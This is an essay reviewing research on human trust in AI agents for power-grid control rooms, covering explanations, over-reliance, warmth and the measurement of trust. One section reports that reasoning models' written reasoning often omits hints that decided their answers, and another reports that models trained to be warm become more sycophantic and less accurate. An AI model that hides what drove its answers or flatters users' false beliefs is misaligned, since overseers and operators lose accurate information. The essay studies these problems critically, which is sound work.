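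This list of requirements is sensible, but it is weak evidence about credibility. All 12 respondents worked for Sonalysts, the company that ran the survey, and had little or no experience with autonomous agents. They described what they think would win their trust. Experiments are needed to test whether an agent that met these requirements would win their trust, and whether it would deserve it.

### A robot that explained its mistakes

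The US Army ran one such experiment with a simulated version of the Autonomous Squad Member, a small robot that accompanies infantry. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, varied how much of its reasoning the robot shared and whether it made mistakes. Participants monitored a squad of soldiers and the robot on a training course while looking out for targets. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted them and responded wrongly.

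The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) reports that a robot's mistakes affected people's views of it much more than its transparency did. People who saw an error trusted the robot less, however much of its reasoning it shared. They kept rating its reliability lower even after it stopped making errors, though their ratings slowly recovered. They also remained less confident in their own assessments of the robot. Extra transparency increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Neither transparency nor reliability changed how well participants detected targets, how heavy they found the workload or how well they understood the situation.

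It would be a mistake to conclude that explanations are useless. The robot always told participants what it was doing, why, and what it expected to happen. The more transparent version added the logic behind its decisions, so the experiment compared an explanation with a longer one. Participants also only watched the robot and could not overrule it, so the results don't show whether the extra reasoning would have helped them catch a mistake in time. (The laboratory's comparison with people who never saw an error is also hard to square with the paper's abstract, which describes a design in which every participant saw both reliable and unreliable robots.)

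People probably should trust a robot less after it makes a mistake. An explanation that prevented this loss of trust would be harmful unless it showed that the cause no longer applied or affected only certain situations. The slow recovery of trust is more worrying for a control room, because an operator who has seen one bad proposal may keep doubting an agent after engineers have fixed the fault.

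An earlier study in the same project, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen's *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (2017), was more favourable to transparency. It found that transparency affected trust and people's understanding of the situation, with no difference in workload. But the laboratory says most research on transparency had used agents that made no mistakes, and operators mainly need explanations from agents that make them.

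### When explanations persuade too well

An explanation should make people more likely to accept good proposals and less likely to accept bad ones. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments and reports that explanations tend to make people accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it is correct. As a result, the person and the system together do better when the system is right and worse when it is wrong.

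Rodriguez (2023), in *“Good Enough” Agents*, found a similar problem in two experiments with recommendation software, of 526 and 529 people. Explanations and user control, which designers often add to increase trust, could lead to over-trust. Lowering the quality of the recommendations reduced over-trust because people went back to using their own judgement. The result suggests that people check an explanation more carefully when they have recently seen the software fail, though this would not justify making a grid agent worse.

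One cause may be that checking takes effort. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weigh the effort of studying an explanation against what they expect to gain. If an agent is usually right, skipping the explanation is often a reasonable way to save time, but an operator who does this can miss the rare proposal she should have rejected.

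Designers can try to make people think before relying on a recommendation. Le and colleagues describe several methods, such as asking people for their own decision before showing them the recommendation, or making them wait 30 seconds for it. An operator with fifteen minutes to clear an overload could spare 30 seconds. Kornowicz reports that in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, showing recommendations and explanations on request or after a delay reduced over-reliance but did not improve people's overall performance. This is probably because people who resist a system's bad advice also reject some of its good advice.

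### Being credible and seeming credible

An agent is credible if its reports are true, and it seems credible if people believe them. People may believe false reports or doubt true ones because they also judge an agent by cues not intended as reports, such as how fast it answers.

Colombatto and Fleming showed this in seven experiments with between 52 and 113 people each. In the first, participants watched another agent decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how confident the agent had seemed. The researchers described the agent sometimes as another participant and sometimes as a robot, but they generated its choices and response times in the same way.

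Participants inferred more confidence from fast choices, and the effect of speed was stronger for the robot. They also rated the robot as more confident overall (54 against 46 for the person). The gap appeared again when the researchers called the agent a computer algorithm (57 against 48) and when they replaced the patterns with general-knowledge questions, but not in a task about recognising emotions.

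The gap seems to come from what people expect of machines. It was largest at the start, before participants had seen much of the robot's behaviour. In the last experiment, participants judged an agent to be more confident when they had reason to think it was more accurate. Participants in the first experiment also rated the robot more trustworthy and more competent than the person, although the two performed identically. Ratings of confidence and trustworthiness were only weakly correlated, though (0.23).

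If an agent returns a remedy instantly and reports no confidence figure, an operator may assume that the agent is highly confident. Speed can be informative in software that searches until it finds a remedy, because a long search may mean a hard problem, but it means very little in a neural network that does the same amount of computation for every overload.

Slow answers can mislead too. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes research in which brief delays made a chatbot seem more thoughtful and useful. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better*, apparently about the same study, reports that among 240 participants, those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the chatbot more favourably than those who waited 2, even when the answers were identical. These results don't contradict Colombatto and Fleming's, since someone who takes longer over a question can seem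 less sure but more careful. In both cases the timing changed people's opinion of the software but gave them no information about whether it was right.

Such impressions also matter outside the laboratory. In *Tool or Social Actor?*, Klein and Utz (2026) surveyed active users of conversational AI four times to learn whether those who see the software as a social actor find it more credible than those who see it as a tool, and why. The sample fell from 618 people in the first survey to 485 in the last. Within a given survey, enjoyment and perceived intelligence helped to explain the link between how people saw the software and how credible they found it. Social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone, also helped to explain this link in the first survey. Whether people mainly typed or spoke to the software had no indirect effect on credibility through these factors.

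Klein and Utz found no support for this explanation when they followed the same individuals over time. The link may instead reflect differences between people, such as a general enthusiasm for the technology, so we shouldn't conclude that making software more enjoyable makes a given user believe it more. The survey measured only perceived credibility, so we can't tell from it whether users believed the more accurate systems. Even so, enjoying a system is not a good reason to believe a confidence figure it gives in a control room.

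### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A language-model agent can write out its reasoning in fluent prose, which looks like the transparency the military experts wanted. But this explanation helps catch mistakes only if it describes how the agent actually reached its answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the finding shows that a plausible chain of reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

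Testers could do something similar with a grid agent by taking a case in which it proposes using a particular power station, changing only the station's owner, and running the case again. If the proposal changes but the explanation still covers only line loadings, the explanation is not credible, however sensible it sounds. Asking operators whether they found it convincing would not reveal this problem.

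An explanation can also be faithful to the software and wrong about the world. This is easiest to see in simple models that calculate a prediction by adding up pieces of evidence, because the explanation can then list the same pieces. Le and colleagues used such a model to predict whether a house would have a low, medium or high price. Its measure of evidence is

weight of evidence = log (P(x | h) / P(x | not h))

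where x is a feature of the house and h is a possible price band. If 60% of low-priced houses are old but only 20% of the others are, age makes a low price three times as likely relative to the alternatives. The logarithm of 3 is positive, so age counts as evidence for a low price. A negative weight would count against it.

These weights are part of the model's own calculation, so the explanation describes that calculation accurately even when its result is wrong. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one, but the price was high. Every participant who saw the evidence for all three bands chose medium.

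### Showing evidence instead of recommending

Most explainable AI recommends one option and then defends it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, one of Le's co-authors, argued for what he calls evaluative AI, which does not necessarily recommend anything. It can filter out unlikely options, and the person then chooses which of the rest to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. For the overloaded line, an operator might compare the substation change with ordering a power station to reduce its output, and see which facts count against each.

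Evaluative AI is based on the idea that people weighing a decision tend to narrow down the options by intuition and then look for the pros and cons of those that remain. A recommendation interrupts this process and can fix their attention on one answer. Evaluative AI leaves them in control of what to consider, and it is meant for important decisions that don't come up often. But *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) points out in a clinical case study that it takes more mental effort, and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

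Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 people, who each judged 12 houses. They chose the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about the other six, but participants didn't know this. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price bands.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
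|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for a hidden recommendation | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three bands | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The evaluative version gave the best Brier score and took no longer to use. It greatly reduced over-reliance, though it slightly increased under-reliance. However, all three groups scored worse than 0.25, the score a participant would have got by picking any band and claiming 50% confidence every time. Working with a model that was wrong half the time made almost all the participants overconfident.

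Kornowicz tested a similar idea on 375 people and found no benefit. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. Some had no help, and others saw a recommendation, evidence for and against, or both. The evaluative group saw no recommendation and had to press buttons to see the evidence. It had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. However, the differences were not statistically significant.

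The evaluative group did not behave as the theory predicts either. Only 57 of its 91 members opened the evidence in every round. When describing how they had decided, 55% mentioned at least one of the 20 characteristics, compared with 92% of people who had no help. Kornowicz suggests that they may have handed part of the thinking to the software, which evaluative AI is supposed to prevent.

Among other differences between the two studies, Le and colleagues displayed some evidence by default and Kornowicz hid it, but the accuracy of the model may matter more. Evaluative AI helps people when the model is wrong and hinders them when it is right, so its net benefit depends on how often the model is right. In Le and colleagues' results, seeing all the evidence instead of a recommendation made people 20.6 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong prediction, but 6.6 points more likely to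 reject a right one. If those rates held for other models, the gain and the loss would cancel out for a model that is right about 76% of the time. Kornowicz's model was right in 15 of 20 cases, or 75%, so by this estimate evaluative AI would have had little net benefit there.

For an agent that handles 95% of overloads correctly, the same calculation favours the recommendation. This result is rough, because people would probably rely differently on a better model, and operators know far more about their grid than the public knows about strangers' incomes. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equal, although following a bad proposal into a blackout may do a hundred times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Neither study involved experts, the people Miller had in mind.

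*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building evaluative AI systems on computational argumentation, a formal way of representing claims that support or attack one another. Several models with different sources and styles of reasoning would debate the options. This might help with the misleading house, where a single model supplied all the evidence, but only if the models didn't share a blind spot.

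A control room can use different approaches for different decisions. GridOptions, the grid control-room tool, already shows operators several plans. An agent could recommend one remedy when its confidence is high and show the evidence for several when it is low, so that the operator does the extra work only when it is likely to help. Kornowicz describes a 2023 experiment in which Ma and colleagues tested a similar approach. They showed a recommendation when the system was more likely to be right and otherwise gave only the explanation, which reduced over-reliance. The method works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, because an overconfident agent will give a recommendation when the operator needs to see the alternatives.

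## Whether intimacy belongs among the criteria

An agent can state its confidence honestly, explain its proposals well and still be a partner that people would rather not work with. Marot and colleagues cite an MIT experiment as showing that state-of-the-art agents can be frustrating teammates, and that designers need to consider trust and teamwork. Of the three criteria, intimacy comes closest to covering this problem, but the word has had several meanings, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

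### What the word has meant

For Green, intimacy is how safe a client feels confiding in an adviser, which is easy to mistake for informality. In Trusted Advisor Associates' *When It Really Is “Me, Not You”*, a consultant with a habit of candid personal sharing describes learning the difference from a bad experience at a financial services firm. According to *You Had Me at Hello* (2008), a blog post about Green's advice on selling, an adviser can start building intimacy at the first meeting, along with every other part of the equation except reliability.

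Marot and colleagues almost reverse this. Engineers can test an agent's reliability before any operator works with it, whereas intimacy grows with the length of the relationship. Their version of intimacy also depends on how often the agent asks for attention, which the competition represented with its attention budget. The 2025 summary of their work by Leyli-abadi and colleagues defines intimacy in a third way, as explaining incorrect actions.

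An engineer asked to make an agent more intimate might write friendlier messages, give operators more hours with the agent, reduce the number of alarms or add explanations of past mistakes. These are different tasks, and one could succeed while another failed. Explanations belong under credibility. The rest of intimacy splits into four parts, each of which researchers can test.

| Part | Example | A way to measure it |
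|---|---|---|
| Familiarity from shared practice | After months together, the operator knows that the agent copes badly when the wind changes | How well she predicts its proposals and failures |
| Sensitivity to workload | The agent holds back a minor message while she deals with a second outage | How often it interrupts her at busy moments, and how many urgent warnings it delays |
| Fit with her way of working | The agent lists substation changes first because she usually prefers them | How often its first proposal is one she would have chosen |
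| Emotional closeness | She feels that the agent cares about her | Her ratings of its warmth and goodwill |

### Equal scores and a clear favourite

The best evidence that performance scores leave something out comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each player can see the other's cards but not her own, and the pair score up to 25 points by building five stacks in the right order. They can communicate only through a limited supply of hints, so each has to work out why the other gave each hint.

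Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 adults each play three games with each of two agents, without knowing which was which. SmartBot follows rules written by a person. Other-Play uses reinforcement learning, and its designers trained it to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

The scores did not differ significantly. But when participants compared the agents directly at the end, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it more reliable. The only question without a clear favourite was which agent caused more mental workload. Some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One participant no longer saw the point after Other-Play ignored several hints.

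One player scored 70 out of 75 over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot, yet gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. Of the five people whose scores differed most between the agents, four did better with Other-Play. A sample of 29 is too small to establish that the agents were equally good, but these players did not simply prefer the agent they scored higher with.

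The 19 participants who rated themselves as more experienced judged Other-Play much more harshly than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts save effort by recognising familiar situations, which is harder with an unpredictable partner. Grid operators are experts too, so they might react the same way.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 241 people, looked for measurable properties that make an agent a good partner. Other measures of the agent predicted people's preferences better than the team's game score did, which is encouraging because researchers can calculate those measures before anyone has to work with the agent.

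These results do not establish that agents need intimacy. Participants found Other-Play hard to understand and predict, which has more to do with credibility and reliability than with intimacy. The difference in trust is also uncertain, because it appeared only in the final side-by-side comparison. When participants rated their trust after each game, the agents did not differ significantly.

The study suggests why familiarity could help. Some versions of Other-Play use a colour hint to tell a partner to discard the fifth card, and nobody could guess that without watching many games. Human players often agree on conventions before a game and review their play afterwards. An operator and an agent might need similar practice, but three games are hardly enough to show its effect.

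Scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, but the agent changed between the sets, so participants can't have improved by getting to know a particular partner. Within each set, when they kept the same partner, the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. A later Hanabi experiment, in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), gave 94 people only two games with each partner.

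### Trust without a shared history

Marot and colleagues' rule that all three criteria must be high is awkward if intimacy takes months to develop, because a new operator then can't trust the agent on her first shift, however good it is.

Kox (2025) argues in the doctoral thesis *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* that teammates don't need to know each other "personally". A climber can trust the person holding the rope if the climber believes that person understands the task and how the team divides it. A soldier can trust a robot that watches for threats on the same basis. That belief may come from knowing that the rope-holder is an experienced climber or that a certified manufacturer built the robot for the purpose. In a control room, good training and certification might similarly give a new operator grounds for trust.

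A shared history may matter more after a failure. Kox describes a life cycle in which trust forms, breaks down and recovers, with stable periods in between. These phases can come in any order and repeat. The aim throughout is calibrated trust, so repairing trust is desirable only if the agent is trustworthy.

In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) tested trust between strangers. They asked 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter to imagine searching a building for gas leaks after a fire. Each worked with two wheeled robots, which experimenters controlled remotely. Participants scanned ten codes that represented pipework and had to call a robot for help with five of them.

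For half the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes. After the mission, this group trusted the robots significantly less than the other group did. They also gave lower ratings for the robots' integrity and for how well the robots acted as part of the team. Participants rated their trust only before and after the mission, so the ratings could not show whether trust partly recovered once the robots were available again.

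Supporters of intimacy as a criterion would expect people who share a longer history with a robot to forgive such a failure more quickly. This experiment can't test that, because none of the participants had met the robots before. Lower trust was also a sensible response to robots that had just been unavailable when someone needed them.

### Adapting to one operator

Leyli-abadi and colleagues want assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control to learn from operators' actions and adapt how they work with each person. For example, one air traffic controller might usually separate two aircraft by turning one of them, and another by changing its altitude. If both solutions were equally safe, an assistant could offer each controller the kind they find easier to check. This is a sensible design goal, but it does not show that personalised advice leads to better decisions.

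Training an agent to fit a particular person is difficult because the agent may need millions of rounds of practice, more than a person can supply. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes modelling one Hanabi player's decisions and having the agent practise with the model instead. Agents had room to improve at the time, since pairs of people on an online platform averaged 17 points, while the best average for people playing with a rule-based agent was 15.

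Adaptation becomes a problem when an agent copies a person's judgement. If an operator and an agent each fail on ten overloads out of 100, but on different ones, they could handle all 100 between them. If adaptation makes the agent repeat eight of the operator's ten mistakes while its own accuracy stays at 90%, they could handle at most 92, even with perfectly calibrated trust. The operator might well prefer the adapted agent, since it agrees with her more often.

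An agent that always proposes what the operator would have done also can't teach her the new remedies that Marot and colleagues hope for.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues also suggest a use of personal data that avoids this problem. In what they call mirroring, the software shows an operator patterns in her own decisions so that she notices her biases. It would have to keep a record of her habits, and she might reasonably want to know whether her manager could see it. Here Green's original sense of intimacy, the safety of confiding in someone, does apply to a control room. But her safety depends on her employer's rules about the data, and making the agent friendlier would not improve it.

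### Closeness to an AI teammate

The main argument against intimacy is that closeness could raise an operator's trust without making the agent any more trustworthy.

In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) asked 127 people, about three quarters of them students, to imagine working in a team of five organising a book tour. A new data analyst called Dawn then joined the team. Everyone read nearly the same description of Dawn's skills, awards and feedback from colleagues, but one group read that Dawn was an AI agent and the other assumed that Dawn was human.

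| Rating out of 5 | AI Dawn | Human Dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 |
| Cognitive trust (competence and reliability) | 4.24 | 4.28 |
| Affective trust (care and goodwill) | 3.58 | 4.02 |

The differences in overall trustworthiness and affective trust were statistically significant. Both groups had the same evidence about Dawn's work, so the label "AI" changed how people felt about Dawn without changing how competent they thought Dawn was. Across all participants, overall trustworthiness also correlated more closely with affective trust (0.59) than with cognitive trust (0.47). This calls for caution because it suggests that a question about trustworthiness partly measures how warmly people feel.

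The study also found no difference in behaviour, but this is only weak evidence that people can work with an AI teammate without feeling close to it. No one in the study worked with Dawn. Instead, the researchers measured behaviour by asking how the team should make two decisions, for example by leaving a task to a supervisor or by deciding together. The average score was only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, so the AI group had little room to score lower.

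The same two researchers then ran experiments in which people did work together. Hedrih (2024), in *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*, describes both. In the first, 494 people from a German university worked in pairs, a designer and a software developer, to pitch a fitness app. In some pairs the designer believed that the developer was an AI, but it was really a participant who had learned to communicate like one. Trust was higher with a human teammate, but the teams performed equally well. (Hedrih attributes the higher ratings to the developers, which is puzzling because they were the ones playing the AI.)

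The second experiment added a marketing expert to each team and involved 318 people from a Dutch university and the same German one. This time neither trust nor performance differed. The larger team size may explain this, but the participants were also different. These results don't support making intimacy a requirement, since the pairs with lower trust in the first experiment performed just as well.

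These experiments tested what people believed about a teammate, and the imaginary Dawn had a human name in both conditions. They don't show what would happen if designers gave the same agent a more human face, voice or manner.

### Warmer models and more errors

Warmth can also change the agent itself. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and language models, rewrote the models' replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the result. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

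The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. The warm versions made more errors on every task, and the size of the gap depended on what else the user said.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 |
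| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points. Two of these averages are below that range, and the other three are near the bottom of it.)

Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold replies (direct, concise and neutral). The error rates of those models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that scored lower on the knowledge test. A buyer who relied on such tests would probably miss the problem.

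Telling a model to be warm can have a similar effect. The researchers' 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reports that warm instructions caused smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy than training did. Still, when users stated false beliefs, error rates rose by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in another. The preprint calls this a loss of reliability, but "accuracy", the published version's term, is better because the researchers counted wrong answers and did not measure whether a model behaved consistently.

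Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as how much a model's output leads users to infer good intentions, and human raters confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer. The training therefore made the models look better-intentioned while their answers got worse. The experiments didn't measure what users did with the answers, so they don't show whether people believed the warm models more.

The models are also old now, and none was running a power grid. A controller that outputs substation changes has no conversational style to make warmer. The results matter when a language model talks to the operator, either as the agent itself or to explain a controller's proposals.

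In that role, the result for false beliefs is the most worrying. An operator who misjudges where a problem started needs an agent that will contradict her. A warm agent may be more inclined to agree, so its extra mistakes would come when she is already wrong. The same overlap of mistakes makes a closely adapted agent less useful.

### Keeping the useful parts

Someone who wants to keep intimacy as a criterion can reply that only the emotional part is risky. Operators can get used to an agent, and engineers can design it to take operators' workload into account, without anyone becoming attached to it. The evidence so far can't settle the question for control rooms, because hardly any of the studies' participants had relevant professional experience.

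| Study | Who or what it tested | Most relevant part |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues, first Hanabi study | 29 adults, many of them experienced players | Familiarity and fit |
| Milivojevic and colleagues | 20 members of the public and 2 emergency professionals | Familiarity |
| Georganta and Ulfert | 127 people, mostly students | Emotional closeness |
| Team-size experiments, as reported by Hedrih | 494 and 318 people from universities | Emotional closeness |
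| Ibrahim and colleagues | Five language models | Emotional closeness |

The reply is still mostly right, and it is most convincing about workload. Suppose a blackout is as bad as 100 interruptions at a quiet time, an interruption at a busy time is five times as bad as one at a quiet time, and the operator can always prevent the blackout once she gets a warning. The agent should then interrupt her at a quiet time if the risk is above 1%, but at a busy time only if it is above 5%, so a 3% risk can wait until she is free.

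The 2021 attention budget could not make this distinction, because an operator struggling with another outage would still have had a full budget if the agent had been silent. A better test would record how busy she was and count the urgent warnings the agent held back. Without that count, an agent could score well by never disturbing her.

Familiarity is useful only if the operator learns something from it. Before each proposal takes effect, testers could ask her whether she expects it to work. If she spots three of the agent's ten failures in her first month and seven of ten in her sixth, she has come to know the agent. If she still spots three but trusts it more, she has only become comfortable with it. As an example of overtrust, Kox cites a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian while its backup operator was streaming a television show.

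Familiarity is also specific to one operator and one version of the agent. Engineers can't build it in, new operators start without it, and a software update can make an operator's familiarity outdated. It therefore makes more sense as a requirement for training operators than as a criterion for judging the agent. Fit is harmless when it affects the order or presentation of equally good options, but it becomes risky if it changes which remedies the agent rates as good.

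On this evidence, sensitivity to workload should replace intimacy as a criterion. The rule that all three criteria must be high would then also be more reasonable, because an agent could meet it on a new operator's first shift.

### An experiment to separate the parts

Researchers could test this in a grid simulator with trained operators. Every operator would work with the same agent and see proposals of the same quality, mostly sound but with some deliberate mistakes. The experiment would then vary four things independently:

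- **Practice.** Half the operators spend several weeks with the agent beforehand. The others spend the same time in the simulator with a different agent, so they gain as much general skill but don't get to know this one.
- **Timing.** The agent either takes account of the operator's workload or sends the same number of messages at fixed times.
- **Fit.** When several remedies are equally good, the agent proposes either the kind she usually chooses or the kind a colleague usually chooses.
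- **Tone.** The messages are either warm or neutral, with the same facts and the same confidence figures.

There are 16 combinations. Each operator would stay in one practice group and work through the eight combinations of timing, fit and tone, in an order that varies by person.

The important outcome is how well operators tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose they accept 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones when the agent's messages are neutral, but 95% and 50% when the messages are warm. They would probably report more trust in the warm version, but the gap between the acceptance rates would shrink from 60 percentage points to 45. If considerate timing instead led them to accept 92% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, the gap would grow to 72 points, and they would be relying on the agent more wisely.

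Because the proposals stay the same, this design would measure only how tone affects operators. Engineers would need a separate test of whether making the agent warmer makes its proposals worse. They would run the warm and neutral versions on the same overloads, including some where the operator has suggested a wrong diagnosis.

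## How operators' trust is measured

An experiment of this kind can show whether operators accept the right proposals, but operators could do this without trusting the agent, for instance by running every proposal through a simulator. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into three groups: questionnaires, records of behaviour, and bodily signals such as heart rate or brain activity.

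Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals are used to measure different things. In the 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues, as Kohn and colleagues read it, only one of six components is trust itself. The others include what people think of the trusted party, how readily they trust in general, and the risks they then take. Questionnaires can measure the first two as well as trust. Behaviour shows only the risks people take, and researchers hope that bodily signals will reveal trust without questions.

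### Questionnaires

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published what is now the most widely used trust questionnaire, designed for automation in general. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so researchers often reverse the five distrust ratings (a 2 becomes a 6) and average all 12.

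That average can hide the difference between mixed views and no opinion. Suppose an operator gives every statement a 6 because she is both confident in the agent and wary of it, which might be sensible if the agent does very well on calm days and badly in storms. Her score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12, or 4.3. A colleague who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout gets nearly the same score, 4.0.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether a single scale can measure both trust and distrust. They showed 1,485 people in the United States a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, one of which worked well while the other failed. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A statistical model with one dimension fitted the ratings badly. A model with separate dimensions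 for trust and distrust fitted better, though it still missed the usual standard on one of the three measures of fit they used. Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, whereas perfect opposites would have −1. The researchers recommend reporting the two scores separately.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two dimensions but still consider the overall score valid. They note that the second dimension may exist only because some statements are negative. Reporting both scores takes no extra work, so a control-room study can do so before this dispute is settled.

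Their short version is more practical, with three statements that cover the person's confidence in the assistant, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. Operators could answer these several times in a shift, which would be a nuisance with twelve statements. To test the short version, the researchers asked people to read about an assistant that helps customers choose a phone plan. In one study, the bad assistant recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data. In another, it put sponsored plans at the top without telling the customer.

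| What varied | Average trust in the bad assistant | Average trust in the good assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.66 | 5.22 |
| Integrity | 2.92 | 5.30 |

The short version detected both problems, but the scores were too similar to show which one people had noticed. A control-room manager who saw trust fall to 2.8 wouldn't know whether the agent had become less competent or had started to favour its vendor's power stations. None of the three statements mentions honesty, because the statements about integrity did less well in the statistical selection.

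Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant. In the two tests of the short version, trust and a few other variables explained 85% and 88% of the variation in people's intentions. These figures are less impressive than they seem because people stated their intentions in the same survey, and "I would follow the system's recommendation" is close to a restatement of "I can trust the AI assistant". McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions are not behaviour. Neither validation project recruited operators or had participants work with an AI system.

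Many researchers don't use a validated questionnaire. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers with experiments on trust in AI. Thirty-two of them used questionnaires with several questions, drawing on 21 different ones. Nineteen of those 32 papers had altered the wording or length, and none had checked that the altered version was still valid. Mirabile's 2025 doctoral project, *Designing Trustworthy AI Systems for Human-Centric Collaboration*, reports a similar lack of standard measures, based on a preliminary review focused on finance.

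### Questions that match the three criteria

Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, designed for robots, separates competence from character. An early version lists 16 words and phrases in four groups: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. A later version adds a group for benevolence. People rate how well each item describes the machine or say that it doesn't fit, which is useful for anyone who agrees with Ryan that a machine can't be sincere. Kohn and colleagues call it one of the few questionnaires that explicitly build on existing models of trust.

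Neither questionnaire uses the three criteria, but some of the items come close.

| Criterion | Jian, Bisantz and Drury | Malle and Ullman |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "The system is dependable"; "The system is reliable" | "Reliable"; "consistent"; "predictable" |
| Credibility | "The system is deceptive" (reversed); "The system has integrity" | "Sincere"; "candid" |
| Intimacy | "I am familiar with the system" | No direct match, though benevolence is nearest |

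The credibility items cover honesty, which Marot and colleagues left out, but not the usefulness of an agent's explanations or the timing of its alarms, which they included. The familiarity statement covers only a small part of intimacy. It also had the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale in McGrath and colleagues' tests, between 0.33 and 0.39. This makes sense because an operator can know an agent well and distrust it for that reason.

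The nearest match to the full set of criteria is a questionnaire by Körber. According to Kohn and colleagues, its subscales include reliability and competence, understanding, familiarity, and the intentions of the developers. The subscale on developers' intentions covers some of what the 2021 paper lost when it dropped self-orientation. But the subscales don't include an agent's sensitivity to the operator's workload, and understanding an agent is different from being able to believe it.

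No published scale seems to measure reliability, credibility and intimacy together. Anyone who developed one would have to show that operators can tell the three apart. For example, testers could give operators two agents that make identical proposals, but have one agent overstate its confidence. Operators should rate that agent lower on credibility but about the same on reliability. If both ratings fell by the same amount, the scale would be measuring a general impression of the agent instead of separate qualities.

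### Acceptance, checks and changes of mind

Behavioural measures don't depend on how well people can describe their own attitudes. Vereschak and colleagues found them in 25 of the 66 papers that used quantitative methods, and 18 of those 25 counted how often participants followed the system's recommendations. Others timed how quickly participants accepted a recommendation, or counted how often they asked for one.

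Some experiments ask people to decide before they see the recommendation. Researchers can then calculate a switch ratio, which is how often people who disagreed with the system at first end up following it. If the decision is a quantity, they can also measure how far people move:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an operator plans to cut a power station's output by 40 megawatts, the agent recommends 100, and she settles on 70. She has moved 30 of the 60 megawatts between her plan and the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the agent and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

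The drawback of asking operators to decide before they see an agent's proposal is that they rarely work in this order outside the laboratory, according to Vereschak and colleagues. Asking for a decision first is also a method designers use to reduce over-reliance, so the measurement may change the behaviour it is meant to record.

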